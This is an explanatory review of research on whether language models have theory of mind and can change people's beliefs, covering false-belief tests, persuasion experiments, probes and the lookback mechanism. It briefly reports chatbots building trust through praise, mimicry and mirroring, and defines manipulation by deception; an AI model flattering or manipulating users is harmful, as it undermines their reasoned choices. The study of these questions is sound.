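# Social understanding in large language models and their power to change beliefs

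## What would it mean for a language model to understand social dynamics?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it on a vast amount of human writing to predict how a passage is likely to continue, then train it further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of their training text, including arguments, apologies, haggling, gossip, novels and advice columns, shows people dealing with one another. This raises the question of whether a model gains some understanding of social dynamics along with grammar and facts. Social dynamics here means how people's beliefs, aims, status, norms and relationships shape how they interact.

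Some researchers think language models have begun to understand social dynamics. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) credits models with "emerging social-reasoning capabilities" in tasks they complete by acting rather than conversing. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations* quotes Anvesh Rao Vijjini, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, as saying that AI systems "also learn the social dynamics that come with those words". But in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini says of the same work that the models "are simply copying" what happens in real conversations. Both remarks could be true, since a program might reproduce the moves of people who understand one another without having any understanding of its own.

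People who claim that language models understand social dynamics usually also claim that models can change people's minds. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. It is easy to mistake a persuasive model for a perceptive one because most of us expect a salesman who reads his customers well to sell more.

### Four abilities, from weak to strong

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of persuading a friend to go vegan, where it would help to know whether the friend values animal welfare, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking. It would also help to know what the friend already believes. If she already accepts the argument about emissions but eats meat because she thinks vegan cooking takes too long, another fact about emissions won't persuade her.

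The example contains four abilities, each of which demands more than the one before:

1. *Recognising what others believe and want.* From what the friend says and does, the persuader works out that she cares about the climate and thinks vegan cooking is slow.
2. *Predicting what they will do.* The persuader foresees that she will skip any recipe with fourteen ingredients.
3. *Planning an intervention on their beliefs.* Out of everything there is to say, the persuader picks the thing that would alter her choice, perhaps a dinner that takes twenty minutes.
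4. *Changing real people's beliefs by such planning.* The friend does change her mind, and she changes it because the persuader found out what stood in the way.

The last of these has two parts, and the second is easy to forget. An activist who gives every passer-by the same leaflet will persuade a few of them, but this isn't evidence that the activist planned around what each person thought.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

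Understanding social dynamics depends on what psychologists call theory of mind, a term Premack and Woodruff introduced in 1978. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) defines it as "the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others". Someone with this ability can use those mental states to predict or explain behaviour.

The classic test is the false-belief task. Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, somebody moves the marble to a box. A child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally thinks the marble is still there. Her belief has to be false for the test to work. If nobody had moved the marble, the child could answer correctly by reporting where it is, without considering what Sally believes.

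This is a spectator test, in which the test-taker answers questions about characters without interacting with them. Most theory of mind tests for language models have had this form, which is easy to put into text and to grade.

However, a model could give the right answer about Sally without reasoning about her beliefs. As Moore and colleagues note, a rule of thumb such as "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough. The rule links what she saw to what she will do, without mentioning a belief. An even cruder rule may work. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually found there.

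### Predicting a mind and planning to change it

*Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives the fullest account of what such rules leave out. In its example, Harold wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck that he saw this morning in the north lot, but the truck has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can correctly predict that he will walk north in either of two ways. She may reason that seeing the truck there led him to believe it is still there, and that this belief and his desire for Lebanese food produce a plan to walk north. Or she may have noticed over the months that Harold goes to wherever he last saw the truck.

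Now suppose Grace wants to get Harold to the south lot, and he uses the south door only when the truck is in that lot. His use of the door is then an excellent predictor of where he will go, but urging him to use it won't get him to the south lot. He will step outside and turn north, because his beliefs haven't changed. Getting him to look out of the south window would work, because he can see the truck from there. To choose the window over the door, Grace needs to know which things cause Harold's choice and which merely accompany it.

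Moore and colleagues name this difference. Associative theory of mind predicts behaviour from learned links between cues and actions. Causal theory of mind explains actions as the results of beliefs and desires. Planning theory of mind, a phrase they take from Ho and colleagues, means using a causal model in live interaction to work out how to change what another mind believes or chooses.

Associative prediction may be very good, and it may be all anybody needs in familiar situations, but it fails in new ones. Ho and colleagues remark that Grace might know from experience how Harold reacts to an empty parking lot, but hardly how he would react to finding a gorilla or his grandmother there. The same holds for interventions. Grace could not work out from a record of past lunches how to get Harold to the truck without tipping off their officemate Luke. She can do it by announcing that there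 are free T-shirts in the south lot, because she knows that both men will believe her and that only Harold wants one.

The structure of a causal model of action also makes it possible to test for one. In the standard picture, an action needs both a belief and a desire. *How to Change a Mind* (Wu, Schulz and Saxe, 2024) illustrates what follows from this with a trip to the post office. To get Anne to go, a persuader must make sure that she believes the post office is open and that she has something she wants to send. To stop her, it is enough to tell her that the post office is closed or to post the parcel for her. A persuader that understands this will work on both belief and desire to cause an action, and on either one to prevent it. Wu and colleagues call this kind of planning the "litmus test" of a causal understanding of minds.

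People can also influence one another without any model. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain turn of phrase, she may start to use it more often without wondering why he smiles. Ho and colleagues call this habit, and think it plausible that habits underlie much of everyday influence. Training that rewards some of a chatbot's replies over others could instil persuasive habits in much the same way.

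### Persuasion, manipulation and how to measure a change of mind

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes persuasion as the use of language to get other people "to do, believe, or say particular things". The party trying to change another's belief or choice is the persuader, and the other party is the target.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. Flattery is a common method. VentureBeat's *The power of persuasion* reports that Google DeepMind researchers list praise, mimicry and mirroring a user's views among the ways a chatbot can build trust. Grace's story about the T-shirts is a lie, so it counts as manipulation under this definition, even though it gets Harold the lunch he wanted. A persuader that makes only true statements but leaves out inconvenient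 facts is harder to classify, because it gives reasons but chooses them to lead the target to a conclusion that the full facts would not support.

Researchers measure persuasion by asking people the same question before and after presenting them with an argument. In one study that Scientific American describes, more than 2,000 American adults rated their preference between two presidential candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them, and then rated their preference again. Charts in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI similarly show the change in people's support for a policy after they read a text.

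The raw difference is a little too generous, or sometimes too harsh, because people's answers drift on a second asking. They may have thought the matter over, or guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. A careful study therefore assigns some participants at random to a control conversation, on an unrelated topic for instance, and subtracts their drift:

effect = (after − before, persuasive conversation) − (after − before, control conversation)

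Suppose, with invented numbers, that average agreement rises from 40 to 49 among people who discuss a policy with the chatbot, and from 40 to 41 among people who chat with it about gardening. The effect is 9 − 1 = 8 percentage points. This is a distance along the scale, not the share of participants who changed sides. The same effect could arise if everyone moved by 8 points or if one person in ten moved by 80.

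We also can't tell from the figure why anyone's beliefs changed. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied what makes conversational AI persuasive, and the possible causes it considered included model size, personalisation (fitting a message to what is known about the individual target), extra training for persuasiveness, and the choice of rhetorical strategy. Of these, only personalisation clearly requires any knowledge of the target. As Moore and colleagues observe, a model can also persuade someone with memorised arguments or with facts the person hasn't heard.

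### What would count for the claim, and what would count against it

Success on new cases would be the best sign of understanding, since a model can't have memorised the answer to a situation that nobody has written about. But test items stay new only for a while, because developers keep updating their models. Hu and colleagues warn of "training away", in which a failure becomes public, the example enters the training data, and the next version passes that example with no deeper change.

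A persuader that relies on a picture of its target should notice gaps in that picture and ask about them, as a person would ask a friend what puts her off vegan food. Its next message should depend on the answer. If it sends the same message to two targets with different beliefs, it probably hasn't used the difference. This inference holds only in tasks where different targets need different messages, because one good argument may well suit nearly everybody.

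Another test is to hide the target's beliefs and values from the persuader. If the persuader cannot ask about them, one that relies on this knowledge should do worse, and undiminished success would suggest that it never used the knowledge. If it can ask, a capable planner should recover most of the loss by asking. A model that succeeds when given the target's beliefs and values, but fails when it has to find them out, can use information about a mind but not obtain it. Moore and colleagues built their game MindGames around this comparison. They concede that failure might also come from weak memory or from trouble with long plans of any kind.

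If a model's performance collapsed when a task was changed slightly, that would count against the claim that it understands social dynamics. In one well-known story, Sam reads the label on a bag of popcorn, which says "chocolate", and the model has to say what Sam thinks is inside. If the bag is changed to a transparent one, Sam can see the popcorn. A model that still answers "chocolate" seems to have learned the story without learning that Sam's belief depends on what Sam can see. Hu and colleagues advise some caution even here, because the altered version also tests whether the model connects transparency with seeing, and people may find it harder too. They recommend giving the same altered items to human participants instead of assuming that humans would get them all right.

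If a model succeeded only because it gave so much information, that would also count against the claim that it understands social dynamics. A persuader that states every relevant fact will include the decisive one fairly often, whoever is listening. To detect this, an experiment needs a target whom some facts would persuade and others would dissuade, so that stating every fact fails.

### Performance or a causal model

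Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over whether models have a theory of mind comes from two meanings of "have". Suppose a person observes an action *A* and infers a mental state *M* from it by some mental process *f*, while a language model reads about the same action and reaches its own answer *M′* by its own process *f′*. Having a theory of mind could mean that the model gives the same answers as people (*M′* = *M*), or that it also uses the same process (*f′* = *f*). A still stricter requirement is that the shared process be theory-like, meaning that the observer has a model of how minds produce actions and runs it backwards to infer the mental state from the action.

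Those who judge models by performance can point out that we judge other people's social understanding by what they say and do, without inspecting the process behind it. Psychologists have long done the same with small children. The psychologist Michal Kosinski turned this into a dilemma, which *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2025) restates: either accept the tests and grant theory of mind to the models that pass them, or deny it to the models and reconsider the tests.

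Hu and colleagues, who favour looking for the underlying process, think the dilemma is false. They imagine an engineer who hears of the mirror test, in which a child with a red dot on her forehead shows that she recognises her reflection by touching the dot. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors register red. The robot passes without recognising itself, but the test may still be a good one for children. Similarly, a lookup table that returns correct products has not learned to multiply.

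The performance camp can reasonably reply that one rule is enough to pass one test, but no lookup table could cover all of social life, and a system that answers well across thousands of unfamiliar stories is no longer much like the robot. People also often rely on habit and association, so requiring causal reasoning on every occasion would disqualify much ordinary human tact. The other side can accept this and still require the ability to switch to a causal model when familiar patterns fail, as Grace does with the T-shirts.

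How much the disagreement matters depends on the ability in question. For recognising beliefs and predicting actions, a record of right answers over a wide range of new cases is most of what we need. But planning theory of mind requires a causal model by definition, and good performance can only be evidence that a system has one. In 2024 James Strachan, who led a large comparison of language models with people, said in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Outperforms Humans in Theory of Mind Tests* that the field had no method for establishing whether theory of mind exists in a system. Without such a method, the strength of the evidence depends on how many other ways a system could succeed at the task, and in ordinary persuasion there are many.

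## Can models tell what other people believe and intend?

Without social understanding, a model has fewer ways to pass a spectator test than to persuade someone, because the tester writes the story and decides the right answer in advance. Researchers have argued since early 2023 about how many ways remain to pass these tests without understanding. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers 58 papers and reports that most of the work has used false-belief tasks and tested OpenAI's GPT models.

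### The popcorn bag

Kosinski (2023) started the dispute by reporting, in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, that OpenAI's latest models could solve false-belief tasks about as well as young children. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of something, which tests whether the model can track the bag's actual contents. In the second, she phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of something, which tests whether the model can track her false belief. ChatGPT-4 completed the first with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate" in all 1,000 completions.

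Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* in February 2023, the same month Kosinski's first version appeared. He made small changes to Kosinski's stories, such as making the bag transparent. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, often passed the original version of a story but failed the altered one.

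We can see why the transparent bag matters by comparing what three hypothetical models would predict Sam tells her friend. One model tracks what Sam believes, and the other two follow rules about labels.

| Story | Tracks Sam's belief | Repeats the label | Repeats the label unless the story says that Sam looked inside or heard what was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam reads the label on a closed, opaque bag | chocolate | chocolate | chocolate |
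| Sam looks inside before reading the label | popcorn | chocolate | popcorn |
| A cousin tells Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | popcorn | chocolate | popcorn |
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate | chocolate |

Kosinski added the stories in the second and third rows when he revised his tasks in response to reviewers. He also added a story in which the label is correct, then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four to make eight stories. Each story had two sentences to complete, and a model solved a task only if it got all sixteen right. Random guessing between the two snacks would achieve this about once in 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts.

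Scores fell after the revision. ChatGPT-3.5 solved 20% of the 40 tasks, and the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies. Even ChatGPT-4 made some errors on the popcorn bag task, writing "chocolate" in 11.5% of completions when Sam had already looked inside.

A model can't pass the extra stories by only repeating the label, or by assuming that the character must be wrong, because the label is sometimes correct. But a model that follows the rule in the last column of the table would answer all eight popcorn stories correctly. It would fail only on the transparent bag, where it has to infer that Sam can see the popcorn.

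### Giving people and models the same tests

Kosinski took his figures for children from earlier studies, which had used different stories. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) gave eleven models and children aged seven to ten the same tests. They rewrote the standard items and tested understanding of non-literal language and of intentions about other people's intentions, as well as false beliefs. GPT models trained to follow instructions did better than the other models, and often better than the children.

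Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT models and Meta's LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories", in which characters lie, bluff or mislead. In a typical example of irony from *Large language models for autism*, Melissa tells an employee who is watching a movie that he is working particularly hard today. In a typical hint from the same source, Camila says the puppy needs to go outside, meaning that her husband should take it because she is busy.

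GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. According to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, it also beat people on irony, while GPT-3.5 and the largest LLaMA2 model did worse than people. People and models all scored near the maximum on false beliefs, so that test can't show whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 understands more.

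GPT-4 did badly on the faux pas test, which uses stories where somebody says something hurtful or awkward without realising it. Suppose a guest calls a vase ugly, and the host made it herself. To recognise the faux pas, a reader has to infer that the guest didn't know who made the vase, which isn't stated in the story. Strachan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low score to excessive caution about committing to a conclusion, rather than an inability to draw one. Faux pas was the only test on which LLaMA2 outperformed people.

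Strachan and colleagues then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. In an ordinary faux pas story, "she didn't know" is always the right answer, so a model that tends to assume ignorance will score well without weighing any evidence. The researchers concluded that LLaMA2's lead over GPT in the original scores was illusory and possibly came from this bias, whereas GPT's inferences were sound.

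### What newer models get right

All these results concern models from 2023 or earlier. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) gave newer models tests from the battery that van Duijn's group had used with children. Most were reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users can turn this off in Claude, so the researchers tested it both ways. Full marks (1.00) required the right answer for the right reason. A model got half marks if its reasoning came close, or if it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

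| Test | GPT-5 | Claude | Claude, reasoning off | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief (what Sally thinks) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second-order false belief (what Anne thinks Sally thinks) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Strange stories: sarcasm | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Strange stories: double bluff | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
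| Nested mental states, mean of levels 2 to 5 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| New altered false-belief items, mean of 14 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Every model got full marks on the other strange stories, which were about lies, white lies, jokes, pretence and misunderstandings. Some of the lost marks are debatable. In one sarcasm story, a boy cleaning the kitchen opens a cabinet and a bag of flour bursts over everything. His father walks in and says how clean it all is. Claude and Grok considered sarcasm but answered that the father hadn't noticed the flour yet, which de Haan and colleagues admit makes some sense.

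Higher-order belief tests cover what one person thinks about another person's thoughts, for example whether Ama thought that Matthias believed that Hannah liked him. De Haan and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-4 reached adult or near-adult level on such questions. In their own results on nested mental states, models made errors only at the third level, and every model was perfect at the fourth and fifth. A few awkward questions seem a likelier cause of these errors than the depth of nesting, because scores should fall as nesting deepens if depth is the obstacle.

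The bottom row of the table shows weaker results. De Haan and colleagues wrote new items based on Ullman's principles, because his own had been public for years and might have been in the training data. Almost every model failed on two kinds of alteration. In one item, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin then moves it onto a suitcase in the same room and also leaves. Models had to say where Adu would look when he came back. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that he would look on the chest. The answer got no marks, presumably because anyone who walked into the room would see the flower on the suitcase.

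De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail where a person would picture the scene. Claude's wording is equally consistent with it having recognised the plot and given the usual answer. The researchers list no human scores for these items, and some people might well say that Adu would go to the chest first.

Reasoning did help on the altered items, where Claude earned 10 of 14 points with it and 7 without. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new kind of social reasoning. They point to an item in which Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label. When asked why, it corrected itself and said that Jake knew what he had put inside.

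Their battery has no faux pas test and no separate test of social norms, so it doesn't show whether models have improved at either. It covers emotions mainly as consequences of belief. In another version of the shoe-box story, a friend tells Jake that the box holds toys, and he believes it. The task is to judge whether Jake, who loves shoes, is delighted when he finds the box and reads the label. DeepSeek R1 worked out that he shouldn't be, but answered that he was because the question had stated his delight as a fact. Neither this battery nor Strachan and colleagues' measures emotional intelligence in the wider sense of knowing what to do about someone's feelings.

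### A game instead of a story

A model may still recognize the original story in an altered version. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces stories with a one-round game between two copies of a model. The copies play people with professions, for instance a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the same four words, such as *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*, and win if they pick the same one without communicating.

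The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If each player knows the other's profession, both should pick *stitches*, which suits tailors and surgeons alike.
- If the tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, both should pick *scalpel*. The tailor has to give up *fabric*, because the surgeon has no reason to think of it.
- If neither knows anything about the other, the researchers expect both to pick *bicycle*, the common word with no tie to either profession.

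Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word one time in sixteen. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) from Google, nearly always succeeded in the first two situations. Most of the other thirteen models succeeded only 20 to 30% of the time when just one player knew the other's profession. When neither did, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless the instructions told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models succeeded 10 to 30% of the time with that instruction and almost never without it. They often assumed their partner had information that only they had, or picked the word that went with their own profession.

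These results need some caution. The thirteen other models were small or medium-sized, so the results cover only one frontier model and don't show how such models do in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the ten scenarios and graded the models' reasoning, and it may have found its own word associations easier to spot. The answer *bicycle* isn't obvious either, because a tailor who knows nothing about the other player sees two words unrelated to tailoring, one of which is *scalpel*. Rocca and colleagues call the work a pilot study and have not yet tried the game on people.

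Moore and colleagues cite the game, Ullman's stories and a 2026 paper on GPT-4 by Nina Van Rooy as evidence that models perform inconsistently when a task changes slightly. The game doesn't fit this claim well, because it changes much more than a detail of the task.

### Saying what someone believes and predicting what they do

A model may correctly state what a character believes but fail to use this when predicting or judging what the character does. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with short everyday stories in which a character lacks a fact that the reader has. In an invented example of the same kind, a shopper puts a carton of milk in her basket, unable to tell that it has gone sour. The model is asked about her mental state (does she know that the milk is sour?), her behaviour (will she pay for it or complain to the staff?) and whether that behaviour makes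 sense (if she pays, is that reasonable?). Gu and colleagues found a "jarring gap" in the frontier models of 2024, which were more accurate on the first question than on the other two.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, measured the gap in three small models that anyone can download. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B got 99.4% of the mental-state questions right, but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions and 26.2% of the judgements, for an average of 51.5%. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would have got about half of each type right, and the model wasn't guessing on any of them. Something pushed it towards the wrong answer on the behaviour questions, most likely the fact that the reader knows and the character doesn't. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got only 3.1% of the judgements right.

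When the researchers reminded Llama of the character's mental state, its score on questions about behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. Evidently the model could often make the inference but hadn't made it unprompted. Other kinds of help had mixed effects. For example, showing Llama a solved question from a similar story raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues warn against concluding from such gains that the model had the knowledge all along, or from the remaining errors that it is incapable.

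The size of the gap also depends on the test. On SimpleToM, the three models scored 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the applied questions than on the mental-state questions. On OpenToM, another set of stories, the gap never exceeded 8.5 points, and in one case the score on the applied questions was slightly higher.

We don't know whether reasoning models have closed the gap. They have probably narrowed it, because a model that writes "she doesn't know that the milk is sour" before it answers gives itself the reminder that helped Llama. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success in the word game also suggests that the best models can often use a correct belief about someone to make a sensible choice. But Rocca and colleagues saw many games in which models described both players' knowledge correctly and still failed to pick the same word. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models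 match people on many tests but don't always act in line with what they predict about others.

### Contamination, shortcuts and missing human scores

Good scores on the false-belief task are suspect because the task is famous. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) argues that examples of it probably appear in the data used for post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

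Kosinski tried to prevent memorisation by using new stories. A research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, and the models he tested had learned from data collected before September of that year. So the models can't have memorised the answers to his stories, though they may well have memorised the plot. This precaution doesn't work for later models, because the stories have been public since 2023.

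A model that already knows a story's plot can answer questions about it without working out what the characters believe. In *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the criticism that models resemble Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Rocca and colleagues suspect that earlier high scores came partly from matching familiar plots. Their game can't settle this because it removes the plot but also adds the problem of coordinating with a partner, and either change could explain the low scores.

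De Haan and colleagues have seen reasoning models write that they are facing a classic false-belief test, but argue that recognizing the test can't explain why models have also improved on other theory of mind tasks. This is a good argument that familiar plots don't account for all the progress. But they could still account for much of the progress on false beliefs, and Claude's answer about the flower suggests that they sometimes do.

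Critics also complain that many studies have no human scores for the same items. Defenders can point to van Duijn's study, which tested children, and to Strachan and colleagues' study, in which GPT-4 mostly did as well as 1,907 human participants. This is a fair answer for those tests, but matching adults on them is a low standard. Psychologists designed many of them for children, and Moore and colleagues note that adults can score close to the maximum on such tests.

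The lack of human scores is an equal problem for the critics, because people might fail the altered stories too. Even when a model and a person get the same score, it may not mean the same thing. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) describes "considerable debate" over whether the false-belief task measures the same thing in a language model as in a person.

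### What a perfect score would establish

Guessing, reading off labels and assuming ignorance would not explain a model's answers if it made no mistakes on newly written versions of all these tests: Kosinski's sixteen-part tasks, Ullman's alterations, faux pas stories in which the speaker sometimes knows, and SimpleToM's questions about behaviour and judgement. We could then reasonably trust it to say what the people in a written account believe and are likely to do next, and someone would have good reason to ask it for a second opinion on an awkward email.

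Correct answers alone can't show whether a language model has a causal model of beliefs or just many rules of thumb. Each altered test it passes would require more rules, which makes that explanation less plausible but doesn't rule it out. So researchers have also looked for representations of belief inside the models.

We also wouldn't know how well the model would perform without a narrator. The popcorn story states what is in the bag, what the label says and whether Sam looked inside. In a real conversation, the model would have to find out most of this by asking. None of the stories requires the model to do anything about what Sam believes, such as deciding what to tell her so that she leaves the bag alone.

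## Do models track beliefs internally, or match patterns in the text?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer builds on. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a model works out what Sally believes before it answers, its activations should contain some trace of that belief.

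Looking for such traces requires full access to the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders that access to their best models, so the evidence comes from open models, many of them small.

### Reading a belief from the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run the model on many stories, record the activations, and label each story with the fact they are looking for. The probe then learns to predict the label from the numbers:

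probability that the label is "true" = σ(w·x + b)

Here *x* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights that the probe learns, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new stories, the activations contain the fact in an easily readable form.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. After each version, the researchers added a statement about the pitcher that could be true according to Noor, an all-knowing observer, both or neither.

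| Version | Statement | True according to Noor | True according to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | It contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | It contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains almond milk | no | yes |
| Noor misses the swap | It contains oat milk | yes | no |

Probes on many attention heads could recover the observer's view. Probes for the character's view did no better than chance on most heads, but were over 80% accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers. Some heads encoded both views.

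The result for the character is more impressive than it may look. Predicting the third column requires knowing both whether Noor saw the swap and which milk the statement names, because neither predicts it alone. A probe that only adds up weighted numbers can't compute this combination, so the model must already have computed it.

A probe can find information in a model that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Similarly, a mechanic could estimate a car's speed from the vibration of its wing mirror, but holding the mirror still wouldn't slow the car.

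The character's view also seems more fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes later findings that representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes to the prompt, while the all-knowing view stays fairly stable. Nguyen reports that probes get more accurate as models get larger, though even the tiny Pythia-70m represents the all-knowing view accurately.

### Changing the activation and watching the answer

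To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the corresponding activation while the model is running, leave everything else alone, and see whether the model's answer changes.

Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of the most informative attention heads in the direction that their probe identified as "true according to the character, false according to the observer". They then asked the model to choose between two answers about what the character believed. As a check, they also pushed the activations in random directions.

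| Model and intervention | Right when the belief is true | Right when the belief is false | Right on both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

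The random pushes did almost nothing, so the belief direction matters to the answer, though its role is less clear. A push away from reality should help on false beliefs and hurt on true ones, even if the model has no information about what the character believes. This may explain most of the result for DeepSeek, which got hardly any more pairs right. Mistral got nearly twice as many pairs right as before, which suggests that it had information about the character's belief but was too inclined to report the facts.

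The direction also had an effect on other tasks. When the researchers applied the same push to questions about what the character would do next, Mistral's accuracy in false-belief stories rose only from 30% to 40%, still below the 50% it would get by guessing.

### The lookback mechanism

Interventions can also show how a model computes an answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) does this for three open models, the largest of which is Llama-3.1-405B. In a typical test story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing.

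Suppose neither can see the other, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model gets to "coffee" in four steps:

1. *Numbering.* The model marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. *Binding.* It copies the marks for the character and the object to the drink that goes with them. The activation at "coffee" now also carries "second character, second object".
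3. *Finding the right drink.* The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the marks "second character, second object" move to the last token of the prompt. An attention head there looks back for a drink that carries the same marks, and brings forward its number, "second drink".
4. *Fetching the word.* The model looks back once more, this time for the second drink, and retrieves "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call the last two steps lookbacks. They work much as a cloakroom attendant uses the number on a ticket to find a coat. This suits a model that reads the story before the question, because it can store everything under a number and later fetch only what the question requires.

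The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which the researchers wrote a second story where Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They ran Llama-3-70B on both stories, then replaced the activation at the last token of the original prompt with the one from the second story, one layer at a time. After layer 56 the model answered "tea", because by then they were copying over the finished answer. But between layers 34 and 52 it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The lookback account predicts this, because at that stage the last token holds "first drink" rather than any particular drink, and the first drink in the original story is beer. It is hard to see how a learned association between Carla and a drink would have produced that answer.

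Now suppose the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, and the question is what Bob believes the cup contains. Without this addition, the right answer is "unknown", because no drink carries the marks of both Bob and the cup. With it, the model creates another mark at the sentence about who can see whom. When processing the question, the model looks back to this mark and retrieves information about Carla, which lets it answer "coffee". The researchers could switch the answer from "unknown" to "coffee" by copying in activations from a version where Bob can see Carla. They think the model retrieves Carla's number at this point, but stories with only two characters can't show whether it does.

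Prakash and colleagues call this "strong evidence for a systematic solution". It is strong evidence against simple word-matching, at least in these stories. But the prompt told the models that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, so the experiment shows how a model applies this rule, not whether it would use the rule without being given it. The restaurant story also doesn't test false beliefs, because Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no idea.

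### Keeping beliefs apart from facts

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how open models with 7 billion parameters or more handle characters' mistaken beliefs. In one of their extremely short stories, Anna believes the cup is blue, but in reality it is red. The model completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Every story mentions both colours, in varying order, so the model can't succeed by repeating the only colour mentioned or always choosing the last one.

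They found two separate parts in the model. The first, which they call a slot, holds a colour. Replacing that colour changed the model's answer about reality about as much as its answer about Anna's belief, so the slot isn't reserved for beliefs. The second, which they call a router, is located where the model processes the question and selects whose version the model reports. When they copied in the router from a question about reality in another story, the model gave the real colour instead of the one Anna believed, and no colour carried over from the other story.

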